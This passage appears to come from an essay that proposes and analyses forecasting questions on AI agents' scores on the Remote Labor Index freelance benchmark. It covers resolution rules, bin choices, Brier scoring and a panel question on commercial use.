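| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 41.3% | Anthropic |

The test conditions also changed. The leaderboard lists a budget of $30 per project, but the Center for AI Safety gave its newer agents $50 and gave Fable 5 $150. These agents also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticize their work. So some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may come from better conditions.

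The number of projects also needs checking. Mazeika and colleagues planned to calculate scores on 230 private projects and publish the other ten, but most leaderboard scores fit only a total of 240. For example, 0.83% is two projects out of 240. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, which matches 37 out of 230, while the current 15.8% matches 38 out of 240. A change in the number of projects counted could explain the revision.

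The question also has to require human judges. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, GPT-5.5 scored 17.9% instead of the 6.25% it got from human judges, and Opus 4.8 scored 18.8% instead of 8.33%. One reason is that a judge has to open the files in professional software to notice certain faults. For example, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, not from its crude 3D model.

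### The numerical question

A full version for 2027 could read:

> **What will be the best Remote Labor Index score of any AI system released by December 31, 2027?** The possible answers are below 50%; at least 50% but below 65%; at least 65% but below 80%; at least 80% but below 90%; and at least 90%. Forecasting runs from January 1 to December 31, 2027 (UTC). The score is the automation rate on all 240 projects of the October 2025 version, with human evaluators deciding which ones pass. If the publishers report only the 230 private projects, that figure counts. The Center for AI Safety or Scale AI must publish the score, or publicly confirm a developer's figure, by March 31, 2028. Later corrections do not count. By December 31, 2027, the public must be able to buy access to every model and tool in the system, in at least one country and without special vetting. The system may combine several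 models and use any software, but it may not have human help or access to the professionals' finished work. Refusals count as failures. The system may spend up to 24 hours on each project and an average of $200 per project at public prices. The administrators will assume it kept to these limits unless the publisher reports otherwise. If the publishers replace 12 projects or fewer, the revised version counts as the original. If they replace more, only scores on the original count. If both publishers announce before December 31, 2027 that they have stopped using the original, the administrators will annul the question. If nobody tests the best system, the highest published score still decides the answer.

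The lowest bin edge, 50%, separates real progress from a standstill. On a fresh set of 240 similar projects, luck would typically move a score near 41% by about 3 points in either direction, so a system no better than Fable 5.2 would have less than a 1% chance of reaching 50%. The 80% edge matches the threshold in the deadline series below, so answers to the two questions can be checked directly against each other. The 65% edge divides the wide gap between 50% and 80%. Above 90%, a system fails at most 24 projects, and evaluator mistakes could account for many of those failures.

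The edges also mark roughly equal steps of progress. The odds of passing a project are 1 to 1 at a score of 50%, about 2 to 1 at 65%, 4 to 1 at 80% and 9 to 1 at 90%, so they roughly double from each edge to the next. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026, which means the odds doubled about every two and a half months. If that continued, the best score would pass 80% around the end of May 2027 and reach about 96% by December.

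But that trend compares scores from different test conditions and different publishers, and the remaining projects may be the hardest. An illustrative forecaster who gives the trend some weight might answer:

| Below 50% | 50% to under 65% | 65% to under 80% | 80% to under 90% | 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 15% |

The publication deadline is three months after the release deadline because judging a system takes time. Three evaluators who each spend 11.4 minutes on a project, the average in the original study, need 137 hours to judge one system. If the two deadlines were the same, a system released in December would have almost no chance of counting. The later publication deadline fixes this, but forecasters have to wait longer for their scores.

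Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*, a market on a question from AI Digest's 2026 survey, handles late results differently. If a model comes out in 2026 but is evaluated later, a named judge, Eli Lifland, may decide to include the result. This is more flexible, but forecasters have to guess whether he will include it.

**What counts as released.** *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that paying customers could use Fable immediately, but only vetted users could use Mythos. Google had likewise limited its new Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders. The question therefore counts Fable, and will count Mythos and Gemini 4 Carbon only if they become generally available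 by the deadline.

This rule leaves out some of the strongest systems, but outsiders often can't test those. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* notes that nobody could independently evaluate the unreleased Mythos 5. Even the public Fable 5 was awkward to test, because its safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index to an older model, Opus 4.8. Some testers wanted to measure Fable alone, and others wanted to measure what a customer gets. Allowing combinations of models and counting refusals as failures fits the second approach.

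Manifold limits the budget to "human cost parity": an AI system may not spend more on computing than a person would be paid for the same work. To work out the limit, someone has to rank the projects by what people charged for them, but most of the projects are private. The $200 limit is simpler. It equals the median price of the human work and is above the $150 that Fable 5 had. It will buy more computing as AI gets cheaper, and Fable 5.2 already costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1.

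### The deadline series

> **Will an AI system released by [date] score at least 80% on the Remote Labor Index?**
>
> The dates are June 30, 2027; December 31, 2027; June 30, 2028; and December 31, 2028. The Center for AI Safety or Scale AI must publish or confirm the score within three months of the date. The numerical question's other rules apply, with each question's date in place of December 31, 2027. Forecasting on each question opens on January 1, 2027 and closes on the question's date. A question resolves "yes" as soon as a qualifying score appears.

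The same forecaster gives 10%, 40%, 55% and 70% for the four dates. The answers never fall as the deadline moves later, and the 40% for December 2027 equals the sum of the 25% and 15% in the two highest bins. If the forecaster had said 30% for that deadline, one of the answers would have to change.

The match isn't perfect if the index is retired. If a system scores 82% in May 2027 and the publishers retire the index in October, the question with the December deadline has already resolved "yes", but the administrators annul the numerical question. Forecasters who expect this could give slightly different answers to the two questions without contradicting themselves.

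Suppose that by July 1, 2027 nobody has published a qualifying score and the forecaster has learned nothing else. If publication were immediate, the usual update would be to remove the 10% for the first half-year and divide the rest by 90%. But a system released in June may not have a published score yet. If the forecaster thinks half of any first-half successes would still be unpublished, only 5 percentage points are ruled out, and the other 95 remain possible.

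| Released by | Forecast at opening | July 1, if scores appeared at once | July 1, allowing for late scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2027 | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| December 31, 2027 | 40% | 33% | 37% |
| June 30, 2028 | 55% | 50% | 53% |
| December 31, 2028 | 70% | 67% | 68% |

In practice, a forecaster would also consider the scores published by July. A best score of 75% would justify raising the December forecast, and a best score of 50% would justify cutting it by more than the formula does.

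### Scoring one outcome

Suppose the best official score for 2027 is 72%. The forecaster gave 10%, 30%, 60% and 85% to scores below the four edges, and the outcome is below only the last two. The Brier scores at the edges are 0.02, 0.18, 0.32 and 0.045, so the ordered score is their average, 0.14. Someone who gave 20% to every bin would score 0.20, which is worse.

The December 2027 question resolves "no", and the forecaster's 40% forecast has a Brier score of 0.32, the same as at the 80% edge. A tournament that ranked forecasters on both questions would therefore count the same error twice. It could avoid this by publishing the December 2027 forecast but leaving it out of the ranking.

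### A panel question about commercial use

A system could pass 80% of these projects and still be of limited use to businesses. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that require talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean AI can automate whole professions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

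The companion question asks what clients do:

> **Will a panel say that AI agents were in ordinary commercial use for freelance projects in December 2027?** The panel will decide whether this was true in at least three of five fields: graphic design, video, architecture, audio production and data analysis. AI agents are in ordinary commercial use in a field if they complete at least 20% of the new projects that clients would otherwise have given to freelancers. A project counts if the client accepts the work, pays no more than a professional would charge, and needs no professional to correct it. Any AI system on sale that month counts, with any tools. The administrators will name nine panelists before forecasting opens on January 1, 2027: three people who buy freelance work, three freelancers and three labor-market researchers. None may work for an AI developer or forecast on the question.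 Forecasting closes on December 31, 2027. In April 2028, each panelist will vote separately, using evidence that was public by March 31, 2028. A majority of the votes decides, and a tie means "no". If fewer than seven panelists vote, the administrators will annul the question. Changes to the Remote Labor Index do not affect this question.

The 20% threshold is a judgment call, meant to be too high for a few experiments to reach. The question requires three fields so that data analysis, where AI is already strong, can't determine the answer alone. The panel will find it hardest to count the projects that clients "would otherwise have given to freelancers", because a company that gives a job straight to an agent leaves no record on a freelance platform. The panelists would need surveys of clients as well as platform data.

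As with LEAP's scenarios, forecasters should also give their own probability that the description will be true. Someone who puts that probability at 15%, and expects the panel to vote "yes" 80% of the time if the description is true and 5% of the time if it isn't, should forecast a 16% chance of a "yes" vote. The two numbers are close here only because the chance of a wrong "no" vote nearly cancels the chance of a wrong "yes" vote.

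### Three awkward futures

In January 2028, a laboratory reports a score of 85% for a system it released in December. The official publishers don't test the system or confirm the score by the end of March, and the best result they have published is 72%. The numerical question resolves to the middle bin and the question with the December deadline resolves "no", even if the 85% is accurate.

Forecasters have to allow for late or missing reports. The 40% forecast could come from a 50% chance that an eligible system is good enough and an 80% chance that, if so, the publishers report it in time. A reader who cares about the ability would want the 50%. An extra question that accepts developers' own figures would help separate doubts about AI progress from doubts about testing.

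AI Digest's 2026 question could already have this problem, because it uses only official releases. In Manifold's version, the top score on the official leaderboard in July, 15.8%, falls three bins below Anthropic's 41.3%. Early in 2026, traders gave the lower bin a 20% chance and the higher bin an 11% chance.

The organizers could pay for an independent test. They would need access to the private projects, 137 hours of judging, and up to $48,000 for computing at the $200 limit. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page copies its results from the official sites, so it is a useful backup if those sites go offline, but it can't confirm a laboratory's claim.

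**A new version of the index.** In April 2028, the publishers replace the projects with harder ones and stop using the originals. The best system scored 76% on the old version and scores 40% on the new one. Manifold's rule would switch the question to a clear successor of comparable scope, so the measured score could fall even though AI had not got worse. Under the rules here, the administrators annul the two 2028 deadlines. Annulling them avoids an argument like the one over OpenAI's deleted risk category, but forecasters get no score for more than a year of work.

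Annulment also changes the best forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects a pass by the end of 2028 in 70 of 100 possible futures. In 20 of the 100, the old index disappears before anyone passes, which annuls the question, and half of those 20 would have led to a pass. That leaves 60 yeses and 20 noes, so the best forecast for the scored question is 75%, not 70%. The platform should publish a separate forecast of whether the index will survive, so that readers can see how large this effect might be.

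Switching to another measure would be difficult. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did not do worse on projects that took people longer, so METR's time horizon can't replace a missing score. Converting scores between the old and new versions of the test would require results from several systems on both.

**The threshold is reached within weeks.** In this scenario, the Center for AI Safety publishes a score of 83% in February 2027. The questions for all four deadlines resolve "yes" at once, and the illustrative forecaster receives Brier scores of 1.62, 0.72, 0.41 and 0.18. As with overlapping rolling windows, all four scores come from one event. The numerical question stays open, but only its two highest bins are still possible.

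The organizers could prepare a reserve question for this case. The index also has an Elo rating, which is based on direct comparisons between two pieces of work and fixes the professionals' work at 1,000. Systems can score above that, so their ratings can keep rising after the automation rate nears 100%. But the evaluators agreed only 56.9% of the time on these three-way judgments, so the reserve question should use widely spaced thresholds.

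### What the safeguards cost

The numerical question is about 260 words long, including about 40 for the headline and answers. The effects on forecasters in this table are estimates, not measurements.

| Safeguard | Words | Work for the organizers | Likely effect on forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official publication or confirmation, with a later date | 27 | Contact the publishers and wait three months | Some lose interest before they get a score |
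| Definition of a public release | 29 | Check who could buy access | People who follow unreleased models may object |
| Tools and budget | 63 | Check costs if the publisher reports them | Casual forecasters may stop reading |
| Rules for a changed index | 59 | Compare versions and explain any annulment | Some won't risk spending time on a question that may not count |
| Panel on commercial use | About 200 for the whole question | Recruit nine people, gather evidence and run a vote | People who dislike guessing at votes may skip it |

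Fewer than 40% of respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey gave a usable optional interval, which suggests that asking for extra work can lose many responses. A platform could put the shared rules on one page, show the headline and answers first, and let people forecast on a single question. People would then have less to read but would be more likely to miss an important clause, so the platform should at least put "official scores only" after the headline.

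If the organizers still need to shorten the question, they could leave small revisions of the index to the administrators and drop the 12-project rule. They could also drop the 24-hour limit, because the budget already limits how much computing a system can use. Removing the two separate dates would save only a few words but make December releases almost impossible to count.
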